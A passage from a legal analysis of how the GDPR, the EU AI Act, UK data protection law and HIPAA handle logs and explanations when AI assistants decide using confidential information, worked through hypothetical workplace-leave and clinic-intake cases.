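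The EDPB has reasoned similarly about another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to protect children. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that this duty can be a legal basis for using personal data if the platform demonstrates that the use is necessary and proportionate. But they advise platforms not to rely on that duty alone to check users' ages and then store them permanently. A firm that kept Priya's diagnosis because "the AI Act requires logs" would meet the same objection. Article 2(7) of the AI Act would be little help to the firm, because it leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from special provisions such as the one on bias.

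Until December 2027 the firm's position is weaker still. It cannot use a future obligation to turn down a request that Priya makes today.

A conflict remains when the confidential words are themselves the evidence. Suppose the log records only that the assistant read a particular memory entry before it refused, and Priya then has the entry deleted. An investigator can see that the assistant relied on something about her health, but not whether the entry read "in treatment until May" or "treatment finished in May". In the second case the assistant may have misread the entry, and nobody could now detect the sort of fault that logging is supposed to reveal. The Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and Priya and an auditor could reasonably disagree about whether this log provides it.

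If Tom threatens to sue, however, the firm may keep what it needs for its defence, including health data, because Articles 9 and 17 of the GDPR both make exceptions for legal claims. This conflict does not involve the AI Act.

Priya might even want the firm to keep the record. If it used data about her illness unlawfully, she can have the data erased, but that would destroy her proof. Article 18 lets her ask for restriction instead. The firm would then keep the data but could use them only with her consent or for limited purposes such as legal claims.

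### The case for fuller logs

Investigators have good reasons to want detailed logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems share high-risk work. On this view, many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation or unexercised oversight, which lists of system events do not capture. In Tom's case, an investigator would want to know whether the assistant had authority to refuse, whether a manager saw the refusal, and whether anybody spoke to Priya.

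That is a sound objection to many logs, but the remedy is to record more facts about how the people and the assistant worked together, not the diagnosis. A field reading "colleague asked: no" would help the investigator more than the full trace, where a reader has to notice that the question never came up.

*Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's technical guide to the Act, recommends logging each run of the system, partly so that developers can identify the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. They can study only the inputs that the firm has stored. In the leave case, the input that caused the trouble was Priya's memory entry.

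A harder objection to answer is that some faults fit no field because nobody foresaw them. Suppose the assistant had written in its trace that Tom's sister could surely look after their father. An auditor who read this would suspect prejudice at once, but the fields would show only "refused, minimum cover".

In Ireland, an employee normally has six months to bring a discrimination complaint, though the authorities can extend this to twelve for good reason. A firm that deletes its log as soon as the AI Act allows could have no record of the decision left when a late complaint arrives.

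These arguments justify keeping some free text for some time, but not keeping all of it for as long as the fields or letting every administrator read it. The firm might keep traces for 30 days with tightly restricted access, review the refusals in that time and set aside any that someone disputes. It would still need an Article 9 condition for traces that contain health data, and it may struggle to find one for undisputed decisions.

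### Priya's entry, field by field

The transcript of Tom's request had six entries. The table shows how the two laws apply to each, assuming the assistant is high-risk and no dispute has begun.

| Entry | What Article 12 probably requires | What the firm could store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom's request | When he applied, and for what | Dates and type of leave, without the remark about his father |
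| Staff database result | The facts to which the assistant applied the rule | Two engineers qualified, minimum one, with codes in place of names |
| Memory result | That the assistant read an entry about a colleague | Entry number, type of data, "not for sharing" |
| Reasoning trace | The step that settled the result, but not the free text | Colleague judged unavailable. Colleague asked: no |
| Decision | The result and the rule | Refused, minimum cover, model version, human review: none |
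| Message to Tom | The output | The full message |

The right-hand column still shows an auditor that the assistant never asked the colleague, and it does not mention cancer.

The record is still not anonymous. Only two engineers qualify for the site, so anyone who knows the team can work out who the colleague is, whatever code the firm gives her. If the log lists the type of data as "health", it also reveals that Priya is ill. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact has the same protection as the fact itself. The case concerned Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, in which a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation. Article 9 therefore probably covers even this thinner record.

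The firm could write "restricted" instead of "health". Its administrators would then learn less, but so would an auditor looking for misuse of health data. The firm could solve this by showing the category only to the auditor, but it would then have to maintain two views of the same log.

On 12 October, when Priya first spoke to the assistant, the firm had a simpler opportunity to keep her diagnosis out of the memory result and the trace. To move her site visits, the assistant needed to remember only "no site visits until May, private", but it saved her illness as well. If it had stored only the shorter note, it might still have refused Tom and failed to ask Priya, but the memory result and the trace could not have copied a diagnosis from the note. Her original message would still have been in the chat history until the firm deleted it.

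### What the regulators have published

Firms have had to work most of this out without official guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. The EDPB is drafting joint guidelines with the European Commission's AI Office (EDPB, *109th Plenary meeting*). In January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which is the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, expected the guidelines to be published later that year. In March, an official said they would not wait for the amendments to the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). The week the European Parliament approved those amendments, the IAPP wrote that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

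As of 5 December 2026, no draft of the guidelines appears to have been published. An EDPB legal officer has named transparency as one of the topics, but it is unclear whether the guidelines will cover logs.

The UK has no equivalent of Article 12, although the AI Act can apply to a British firm if people in the EU use its system's output. British firms otherwise follow the UK's own version of the GDPR, which has much the same rules on minimisation, health data, notice and erasure. Regulators may apply similar rules differently. Jameson found in *Mind the gap* that British and EU guidance for developers of generative AI broadly agrees but differs on documentation and special category data.

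In January 2026, the ICO set out its early thinking on agents and warned about those whose purposes are too broad and those connected to databases they do not need. An assistant that shares one memory across all its tasks, from site visits to staff leave, risks both problems.

On 8 October the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page document describes how the regulator currently interprets the law on agents. It is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

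The UK ICO made 30 requests for evidence, by Rijo's count in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026). One theme is how companies keep each user's data from other users, which the invented firm does not do. The regulator also wants to see structured, tamper-evident logs that link each action to the agent responsible, and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. In the leave case, the audit trail would have to show that the agent used Priya's data. Without that entry, she might never learn that her illness decided a colleague's leave, but the entry would also identify her to everyone else who could open the log.

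## When the person decided about asks for the reasons

Tom doesn't have to ask for the assistant's log to ask why it refused his leave. EU law entitles him to an explanation. The firm writes it, so it can try to leave out Priya's illness. But her illness is the reason for the refusal, and without it Tom may not be able to tell whether the refusal was fair.

### Tom's rights under EU law

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them and obtain a copy. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has a month to reply.

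The right to an explanation depends on Article 22, which covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The assistant refused Tom without involving a human, and losing three months of caring for his father is probably significant enough. There must also have been a decision. In one case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score, and Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set aside a ruling in his favour because the lower court had never established what decision followed.

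The firm might have a manager sign off on the assistant's refusals so that Article 22 doesn't apply to them. This would probably fail if the manager simply accepted them. In a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated a credit score as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof relied on that judgment.

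Article 22 also prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The firm would struggle to show that it needs software to decide on leave when a manager could do it. Even a permitted decision must not rest on health data, with narrow exceptions. The wording does not limit this rule to the health of the person decided about, so the firm may have broken it by using Priya's illness against Tom. The penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Uber's €825 million fine to automated decisions under Article 22.

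Article 86 of the AI Act gives a similar right to people affected by decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The firm would have to explain the assistant's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article also covers decisions that a human makes using the system's output, so the firm could not avoid it by having a manager make the decision that way. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke concludes in *Right to explanation* that the article adds little to the GDPR, except on the AI system's role in the procedure, including how several systems interacted.

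Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) gave the start date of Article 86 as 2 August 2026. But the main Annex III rules now start in December 2027, so Tom would probably struggle to rely on the article before then. Two national courts have already asked the CJEU about Article 86. One, in Bulgaria, asked whether a phone company's customer can demand the algorithm behind a decision. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither case could succeed on Article 86 yet.

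The important limit for Priya is Article 15(4) of the GDPR, under which Tom's right to a copy of his data must not "adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". That provision mentions only the copy, so it is less obvious what limits the explanation.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on both points is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a ten-euro-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the judgment. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her.

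Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told CK, and lost in 2019. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the court found that this did not let her understand how it had produced her score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had said enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling.

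CK challenged the city's refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the data it had used about CK, its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

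The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK suggested that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment was that she could not afford ten euros a month. But the list of scores would contain other people's data. The court asked the CJEU what CK was entitled to see, and whether a judge or regulator could look at the other people's data in her place.

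### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let her give her view and contest the decision. She must be able to tell which of her personal data the company used, and the complexity of the process does not excuse the company from explaining it.

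Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. An AI agent's transcript is a detailed description of every step, so if the firm sent Tom all six log entries, it would expose Priya and might still owe him an explanation. He could separately ask for a copy of his own data in the transcript. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU in CK's case, pointed out that such a copy may have to include extracts or whole documents if the data can't be understood without them.

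The words "actually applied" rule out a false reason, so the firm could not tell Tom that Priya had booked a holiday. The firm may have more difficulty than a credit bureau in knowing which procedure its system applied, because the trace may not show it.

The judgment also fits Tom's case less well than CK's. CK's score came from facts about her, but the assistant refused Tom mainly because of a fact about Priya. The CJEU described the right as one to an explanation of how the organisation used the person's own data. A firm could read this narrowly and explain only what the assistant did with Tom's dates and job. Tom could hardly contest the refusal with only that explanation, so the narrow reading would defeat the purpose the CJEU gave the right.

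Advocate General Richard de la Tour thought that the explanation should not, in principle, include other people's data, though organisations could offer anonymised examples of similar decisions. He accepted that leaving those data out might sometimes make it impossible for a person to check the explanation. Anonymised examples would not help much in Tom's case, because he would recognise the other engineer.

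### Who decides what Tom may learn about Priya

Austrian law generally let companies refuse access if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this rule because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case, and a country cannot fix the result in advance. Where possible, organisations should inform people in a way that does not infringe anyone else's rights, but they may not use those rights as a reason to refuse all information.

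If an organisation believes that the information it owes someone contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU took this approach from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, its 2023 judgment that a national court may read personal data to decide whether the opposing party should receive all or part of them.

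For Tom's request, the firm would probably proceed as follows:

1. It sends him the data that concern him alone, such as his dates, his remark about his father and the refusal.
2. It keeps back Priya's memory entry, which is not about him.
3. It drafts an explanation that leaves out her illness.
4. If it believes that a proper explanation has to include information about her, it sends the regulator the draft, the reasoning trace and the memory entry.
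5. The regulator decides what Tom receives.

The regulator's staff would learn about Priya's cancer, but they have a legal duty of secrecy and could demand the file anyway.

Step four is awkward because even "the other engineer was unavailable" gives Tom information about Priya, as he knows who the other engineer is. Read strictly, the judgment would make the firm consult the regulator before it explained almost any automated decision that depended on a colleague's availability, which would be unworkable. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* warns of a further burden on regulators. One of Bavaria's two data protection authorities received 9,746 complaints in 2025, up 61 per cent in a year, according to PPC Land's *EU court's top adviser says data watchdogs must honor GDPR access requests* (2026). It would be more practical to send the regulator only the passages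 that the firm wants to withhold and the person seems to need, but the CJEU did not word its judgment that way.

The judgment also leaves the timing unclear. In CK's case, a regulator and several courts were already involved. The CJEU did not say whether a firm that receives an ordinary request must contact the regulator itself or may wait for a complaint, nor what happens to the one-month deadline in the meantime.

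The regulator must weigh Priya's interests, but the CJEU did not say whether anyone has to tell her about the request or ask what she thinks. She might be happy for Tom to know that she cannot cover for him, as long as nobody tells him why.

The Vienna court also asked which rights CK would keep if only a judge or regulator saw the protected material. The CJEU did not list any. The EU's trade secrets directive, which the Vienna court had looked to for guidance, lets judges restrict a document to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side as well as the lawyers. This may work for a company's formula, but in Priya's case the person from the other side would be Tom.

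Once a file reaches the regulator, someone might also be able to request access to it there. Joachim Lindenberg, a journalist, asked the same Bavarian authority for his data in a complaint file, and it refused because Bavarian law barred all access to such files. In *Conclusions de l'avocat général*, Norkus (2026), another of the CJEU's Advocates General, advised the court to reject that ban. Norkus argued that regulators must answer access requests like any other controller, though they can redact other people's data and do not have to disclose the whole file. If the CJEU agrees, Priya's privacy could depend on the regulator's redaction as well as the firm's. The judgment was due on 5 November 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Bavaria's data watchdog faces November 5 EU ruling on access requests*.

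### Later rulings

German courts have disagreed about what people may demand. In early April 2025, LG München II (2025), a regional court in Munich, held that a company did not have to explain its scoring logic where Article 22 did not apply, and that it could protect its algorithm as a trade secret. Later that month, LG Bayreuth (2025), another regional court in Bavaria, required an explanation of how each input had affected a score and with what weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a defence.

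A court in Wiesbaden went into more detail that November, in the case of someone who had been refused a €5,000 bank loan. The court said SCHUFA had to rank the factors by their influence on the applicant's score and explain how changes in the data would have altered it. SCHUFA could keep its formula and comparison groups secret, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

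In these cases, the secret belonged to a company, so the courts did not have to decide how much an applicant may learn about a colleague's cancer. But the rulings suggest that a court would not accept a general sentence about staffing rules if the assistant's decision depended on something more specific.

The firm could also object to Tom's motive. In March 2026, the CJEU held that an organisation may treat even a first access request as abusive if it can prove the abuse. Tom's request would be hard to call abusive, because he wants to contest the decision, which is what the right to an explanation is for. But the European Commission has proposed letting organisations refuse people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data, according to Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler*. If that becomes law, the firm might argue that Tom's request is about his leave rather than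 his data.

### The British test

In the UK, the firm itself would first decide what to withhold. Paragraph 16 of Schedule 2 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* lets an organisation withhold information about another person who can be identified from it, unless that person has consented or disclosure would be reasonable without consent. The exemption covers the explanation as well as the copy. When judging whether Tom could identify someone, the firm must consider what he is likely to know already or find out.

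The ICO's *Exemptions* divides the test into three steps. First, the firm asks whether it can answer without identifying the other person. The ICO gives the example of someone who complained to a council about a neighbour's noise and now asks for the file. Blacking out the neighbour's name achieves little, because the person asking knows who lives next door. It would achieve just as little in Tom's case, because he knows the other engineer just as well.

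The firm next checks whether Priya has consented. She has not, and the firm does not have to ask her. The ICO advises that asking may be inappropriate if the person is an employee, who may not feel free to refuse, or if the question would reveal something about the requester. Asking Priya whether Tom may know about her cancer would put pressure on her, and she could also learn from the question that Tom's father needs care.

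Without consent, the firm must decide whether disclosure is reasonable anyway. The Act lists five factors:

- the type of information
- any duty of confidentiality owed to the other person
- any steps the firm has taken to seek consent
- whether the person is able to consent
- any express refusal

The ICO adds other factors, including what the requester already knows and how important the information is to them. If Priya had already told Tom about her treatment, the firm would have less reason to hide it from him.

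According to the ICO, it is usually reasonable to withhold another person's information where a duty of confidence exists and that person has not consented. The ICO lists employer and employee among the relationships that generally carry such a duty, and Priya expressly asked for secrecy. Tom has a serious interest in knowing the reason, but the firm should not tell him about the illness. It must still give him as much of the rest as it can, and should record why it withheld anything.

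Sometimes an organisation would reveal a secret just by confirming that it holds certain information. The exemption then allows it to neither confirm nor deny holding it. If Tom asked whether the assistant had used a colleague's medical information, "we cannot share that" would sound like a yes. The firm could instead reply that it neither confirms nor denies holding such information, whether or not it does. It could not answer Tom's whole request this way, because he already knows that the assistant refused him.

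The British procedure spares Priya from having another set of officials read about her illness, and Tom can get his answer sooner. But it lets the firm decide how much to reveal about its own mistake. Tom could complain to the ICO or go to court, but a vague reply might give him no reason to. British courts may consider the CJEU's ruling in CK's case but do not have to follow it.

### Three replies to Tom

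The firm could reply to Tom in more or less detail. Here are three drafts.

| Draft | What Tom learns | What he can infer about Priya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Full:** "The site must always have one qualified engineer on duty. The assistant refused your leave because Priya, the only other one, is ill and may be unable to cover before May. It did not ask her." | The rule, the reason and the assistant's mistake | She has a serious illness, and the firm expects it to last until May |
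| **Partial:** "The site must always have one qualified engineer on duty. The assistant assumed that nobody could cover for you and did not check. A manager will decide again." | The rule and the mistake, but not the source of the assumption | The assistant counted her as unavailable, perhaps by error |
| **Minimal:** "We could not guarantee cover for your post from 1 February to 30 April." | That the firm was worried about cover | She may be away, leaving or ill |

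The full reply would let Tom argue his case best, but it would break Priya's confidence. Leaving out the word "cancer" would not help much if Tom has noticed her absences. Under the British test, the firm should not send this version. In the EU, it should not send it unless the regulator or a court decides that Tom needs to know about the illness.

The minimal reply may cause Priya more trouble than the partial one, though it looks more discreet. Tom knows that two engineers qualify, so he will wonder what is wrong with the other. He may well ask her whether she is going away in February, and she would then have to lie, refuse to answer or tell him. The reply also explains the decision poorly, because it leaves out that software made it and omits Tom's best argument, which is that nobody checked whether Priya could cover.

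The partial reply is true. It gives Tom that argument and directs his attention to the assistant's mistake rather than to Priya. He does not need a diagnosis to object that the assistant should have asked. The reply would probably satisfy the British test, and it is also the best draft for a firm in the EU, although a regulator might want more.

However, Tom would not learn from the partial reply that the assistant relied on a confidence, so he might never ask a regulator to check a record he does not know exists. If the firm added "we have withheld confidential information about a colleague", he would know it concerned Priya. The firm could solve this by putting a standard sentence in every refusal, even those that involve no secrets: "Records behind this decision may concern other people, and you can ask the regulator to check them." Tom would then know where to go, and the sentence would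 reveal nothing about his own case.

The firm must also be able to keep the promise in the partial reply. The manager should ask Priya whether she can cover the site from February to April, without mentioning Tom's father. She can answer yes or no without saying anything about her health. If the manager read the log and refused Tom again because of Priya's cancer, the firm would repeat the original misuse of her data, this time with a human making the decision.

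### What would have changed the result

In CK's case, the CJEU suggested another kind of explanation. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Researchers call such explanations counterfactuals, and Radtke thinks they may be useful well beyond that case. They show people what mattered without revealing the formula, so they seem well suited to a decision that involves a secret.

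How well they protect Priya depends on which fact the firm changes. If it told Tom that the assistant would have approved leave starting in May, he could plan around the date, but he would also learn when Priya is expected to be available again. Combined with the rule about two engineers, that would reveal almost as much as the full reply. Even without an explanation, Tom could find the date by applying for different months and seeing which ones the assistant approved.

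It is safer to vary the reason for Tom's leave. The firm could tell him that the assistant would also have refused the same three months for study or travel. This would address any suspicion of prejudice against male carers without mentioning anyone else. It also fits the CJEU's wording closely, because it varies Tom's own data.

The most useful explanation to give Tom might be that the assistant would have approved his leave if it had found cover for the site. He could then propose an engineer from another office. He would still infer that the assistant had ruled Priya out as cover, but not why.

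The firm has to check whether such statements are true. A credit bureau can enter a different income into its formula and read off the new score, but an AI agent may answer the same request differently each time. The firm would therefore have to run each version of the request several times with the same model, rules and stored memories. If the assistant refused men who wanted to care for a parent but approved the same dates for study, the firm would have found a fault that the reasoning trace did not show.

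A counterfactual about Tom's own data cannot reveal the main cause of the refusal, which was information about Priya. The firm could rerun his request without her memory entry and see whether the assistant approved it. The result would help an auditor more than Tom, since sharing it with him would confirm that the entry existed.

### Evidence from a secret source

The partial reply works for Tom partly because he has little to say about Priya's health. His position would be far worse if the secret were about him. Suppose a colleague, Leila, told the assistant in confidence that Tom's father was well and that Tom planned to spend the three months working for a competitor, and the assistant believed her and refused the leave.

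Tom cannot contest this unless he knows about it. He may have a hospital letter about his father, but he has no reason to produce it if the firm tells him only that it could not approve his request. Leila may have misheard, or she may want the same months off. She can make the accusation at no risk, and an honest investigator who reads only her message might believe it. This is the main objection to deciding on evidence from a secret source, and a powerful one.

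Data protection law gives Tom more here than it does in Priya's case, because the accusation is about him and he can normally ask for a copy of it. But the British exemption expressly covers information that identifies someone as a source, so the firm could tell Tom what the accusation was without revealing that Leila made it. That will not always protect her. If Tom had told only Leila about a job offer, he would recognise her from an accusation that mentioned it, even with her name removed.

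One answer to the objection is that an independent reader can test the evidence for the person decided about. In a Belgian case, the national security authority refused a man clearance for his work because he had taken part in demonstrations, and the regulator checked the data on his behalf. The CJEU ruled in November 2023 that such a regulator's decision is legally binding, as Agence Europe's *Processing of personal data, EU Court of Justice clarifies rules* reported, so the man could challenge it in court. The CJEU also required national rules to let the court examine the regulator's grounds and evidence, even if the man could not see all of it himself.

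This is a good answer when the secret is about Priya. An independent reader could see that the assistant never asked her, compare its reasoning with the memory entry, and ask her whether she could work. Tom would add little by reading about her treatment.

The answer is much weaker for Leila's accusation, because Tom has the evidence that would disprove it. A regulator could see what she wrote but would not know about the hospital letter or any quarrel between them. The regulator would have to tell Tom the substance of the accusation, even though he might guess who made it. If the firm cannot tell him this without breaking its promise to Leila, it should not use her accusation against him.

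Independent checks can also take too long. The Wiesbaden applicant complained about SCHUFA in October 2018. The regulator found nothing wrong in 2020, and the court did not overrule it until November 2025. CK won her case in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the ruling more than five years later. Tom's leave is supposed to start on 1 February, so his best hope is that before then a manager asks Priya about cover, or asks him about his father, and decides again.

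## Medical records and information given by relatives

Doctors often rely on relatives for information that patients leave out. A relative who reports a patient's drinking, memory lapses or talk of suicide may ask the doctor not to tell the patient who said so, and medical law has specific rules for that situation.

Suppose Ruth phones her father's clinic in the United States and reaches its AI intake assistant, which collects information before appointments. She tells it that her father, Frank, drinks most evenings and then drives. She asks it not to tell him, and it answers, "I won't tell him." It then marks his record "unfit to drive". The next morning Frank opens his record on his phone, sees the warning and wants to know who has been talking about him. He lives with Ruth and sees few other people.

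Like Leila, who accused Tom in confidence, Ruth may be wrong. But she may also be the only person who could warn the clinic before Frank hurts somebody.

### Frank's right to see his record

The US health privacy rules, made under a law known as HIPAA, cover health insurers, most clinics and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient data for them. Priya's employer, an engineering firm, would fall outside them. Section 164.524, in eCFR's *Part 164—Security and Privacy*, the government's online edition of the rules, lets patients inspect and copy the health information about them in a "designated record set". The clinic normally has 30 days to act on a request. These are its main grounds for refusing:

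| What the clinic may withhold | Conditions | Can Frank have the refusal reviewed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information from a confidential source | Someone other than a health care provider gave it under a promise of confidentiality, and access would be reasonably likely to reveal that person | No |
| Information that could endanger somebody | A licensed health professional judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger the life or physical safety of Frank or someone else | Yes |
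| Information that mentions another person | That person is not a health care provider, and a licensed health professional judges that access is reasonably likely to cause them substantial harm | Yes |
| Psychotherapy notes | A mental health professional made them about a counselling session and keeps them apart from the rest of the record | No |
| Material for a legal case | The clinic compiled it for legal proceedings, or because it reasonably expected some | No |

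Ruth's message fits the first ground if the assistant's reply counts as a promise. She is not a health care provider, and Frank would quickly guess that she was the source. The clinic does not need a doctor's opinion to refuse him on that ground.

The grounds based on harm are harder to meet. If Frank has hit Ruth before, a doctor could reasonably conclude that showing him her message would put her in danger. If he would only be angry and stop speaking to her for a week, that is probably not "substantial harm". If the clinic refuses on one of these grounds, Frank can ask for a review by another licensed professional, chosen by the clinic, who took no part in the first decision. The clinic must follow the reviewer's decision. Frank has no right to a review when the clinic refuses in order to protect a confidential source, but he can still complain to the clinic or the federal health department.

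The ground for refusing access that requires the least medical judgement therefore also gets the least scrutiny. The best defence is that relatives would otherwise keep quiet, and someone might die as a result. But a husband in a custody dispute could use the same rule to put a lie about his wife's drinking into her record. She could not read it, and the clinic could also refuse to correct it, because the right to correction under section 164.526 excludes information the patient has no right to inspect.

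Frank is slightly better off because he has seen the warning. He can ask the clinic to amend it. If the clinic refuses, he can write a statement of disagreement, and the clinic must attach the statement or an accurate summary to any future disclosure of the warning. But he would be disputing the warning without knowing the evidence for it.

Ruth has less protection than the first row of the table suggests. Under the rule, the clinic "may" refuse access, so it is also free to break its promise and show Frank everything. The rights in these sections belong to the patient, so Ruth cannot use them to make the clinic keep her secret. She would have to look for a remedy elsewhere, probably in state law.

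Frank may also learn the secret from the refusal. When the clinic turns down part of his request, it must tell him the basis in writing and in plain language. "Someone gave us this information in confidence" would let him identify Ruth as the source. Section 164.524 has no equivalent of the British option to neither confirm nor deny that the information exists.

The clinic could have avoided most of this trouble by having a doctor ask Frank about alcohol and driving before anyone wrote a conclusion in his record. Doctors ask many patients these questions, so he would have had little reason to suspect Ruth. His answers, or a blood test, could then have supported the warning, and the clinic could have shown him that evidence.

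### Whether the assistant made a promise

The rule does not define a promise of confidentiality or specify who has to make it. The assistant's assurance to Ruth seems to qualify, although Frank could argue that only a person can make a promise and that nobody at the clinic spoke to her. His argument seems weak because the clinic chose the assistant to take such calls, and a receptionist's assurance would presumably count. The ground also exists to encourage relatives to speak, and Ruth spoke because she believed the answer she got.

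The clinic would have more difficulty if the assistant had replied, "Thank you, I've noted that." Ruth would still have asked for secrecy, but the rule requires a promise. A recorded message at the start of the call, warning that patients can read what relatives report, would weaken her position further. Her protection could therefore depend on how a language model words one sentence, which might change for the next caller.

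A clinic can deal with this by writing the assistant's reply itself. The assistant might say, "I will pass this to his doctor and we will not tell him it came from you. He can see most of his record, so he may still guess." This promises less than Ruth was promised, but the clinic has a better chance of keeping it. Some relatives will hang up when they hear it, which is a serious problem if the patient is driving drunk.

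The clinic also needs proof of what the assistant said. If it deletes the recording and transcript of the call to protect Ruth, it may lose the evidence it needs to justify withholding her message from Frank. It could keep the assistant's reply and the time of the call, and delete her description of his drinking once a doctor has followed it up.

### Whether the log is part of the record

Frank's right of access covers only the designated record set. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information*, in its 2018 edition, defines this set to include a provider's medical and billing records about individuals and any records the provider uses, "in whole or in part", to make decisions about individuals. Records that a vendor keeps for the clinic also count.

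Under that definition, the clinic could not put the assistant's log beyond Frank's reach merely by calling it an audit trail or storing it on the vendor's servers. Each part of the log needs its own answer:

- **Ruth's message** is almost certainly in the set, because the assistant used it to decide that Frank was unfit to drive.
- **The warning** is in the set because it sits in his medical record.
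- **The reasoning trace** is less certain. The clinic could call it a by-product that no human consulted. But the model generated its conclusion from the trace, so the software used it, and if a doctor reads the trace before confirming the warning, the clinic has clearly used it too.
- **A copy kept only for testing the software** is probably outside the set, until somebody consults it to decide whether Frank may drive.

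The department wrote this definition long before clinics had such assistants, so applying it to reasoning traces is a matter of interpretation, not settled law. If the trace belongs to the set, the confidential-source ground for withholding information also applies to it. The clinic needs to supply duplicated information only once when it grants access, but to withhold Ruth's remark it would have to find every copy, because one left in the trace would reveal her as the source.

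The exception for psychotherapy notes will rarely help. It covers notes that a mental health professional makes to document or analyse a conversation in a private, group, joint or family counselling session. Ruth's call was not counselling, and no professional took the notes. A therapist's notes qualify only if they are kept separate from the rest of the record, and the exception does not cover prescriptions, test results, session times or summaries of the diagnosis or treatment plan. A therapist who used an AI tool to write up a family session might claim the exception for notes kept in a separate file, but not if the software copied them into the main record. Separate rules on privilege determine whether a court could demand such notes.

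### Records that open automatically

Frank saw the warning within a day because American clinics now release much of the record online without waiting for a request. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, prohibits "information blocking", or interfering with people's permitted access to electronic health information. The ban covered a core set of data from April 2021 and was to cover all electronic health information from October 2022, according to Arvisais-Anhalt, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access*. The law made access faster and easier but did not give patients a right to see more. Developers of record software risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

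The rules contain eight exceptions, two of which matter for Ruth. The first lets a provider withhold information if the provider reasonably believes that doing so will substantially reduce a risk of harm. The provider must withhold no more than necessary, and wanting to keep a confidence or preserve trust is not a sufficient reason.

The second exception protects privacy. It applies when a patient asks the provider not to share information, but here the patient is Frank, and Ruth cannot make the request for him. Providers also may not "improperly encourage or induce" patients to ask. The exception matters to Ruth because it also lets clinics comply with other privacy laws. Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues therefore conclude that HIPAA's confidential-source ground should still apply online, though they suspect that many institutions do not know about it or understand it.

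Clinics may also lack the software to use it. A standard exists for marking parts of a note as private, but Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues found that few providers had adopted it by 2022. A doctor without such software could write one note for the patient and a second, hidden one for colleagues, a practice known as shadow charting. This takes time and can lead to mistakes, because the next doctor may read only one of the two. A patient who usually sees everything may also notice a gap.

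Their paper argues from hypothetical cases, so it does not show how often relatives' secrets leak. But the cases are plausible. In one, a mother tells her baby's doctor that she used drugs while pregnant, and the father reads it in the baby's record. In another, a carer admits to being exhausted, and the elderly patient reads this and feels like a burden.

Relatives can also see what a patient has told a doctor in confidence. Many older patients rely on a relative to manage their online account. If Ruth does this for Frank and he tells his doctor that she has been taking his money, she may read the accusation in his record before anyone can help him. Fewer than a fifth of the US hospitals that give carers access to a patient's account also let the patient hide part of the record from them.

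### How the UK rules differ

If Frank's clinic were in the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 would distinguish the health professionals in his record from the other people in it. Under the Act, it is reasonable to disclose information that identifies a health professional who contributed to the record or was involved in the patient's care. A doctor therefore cannot usually keep an opinion from Frank just because it would identify the doctor as its author. The assistant is not a person, so its part in the decision does not need this kind of protection.

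The same general test applies to relatives as to Priya. Neither that test nor a duty of confidence depends on a promise, so the reply "Thank you, I've noted that" would harm Ruth's position less than it would in the United States. But her position is also less certain, because the clinic has to judge what is reasonable.

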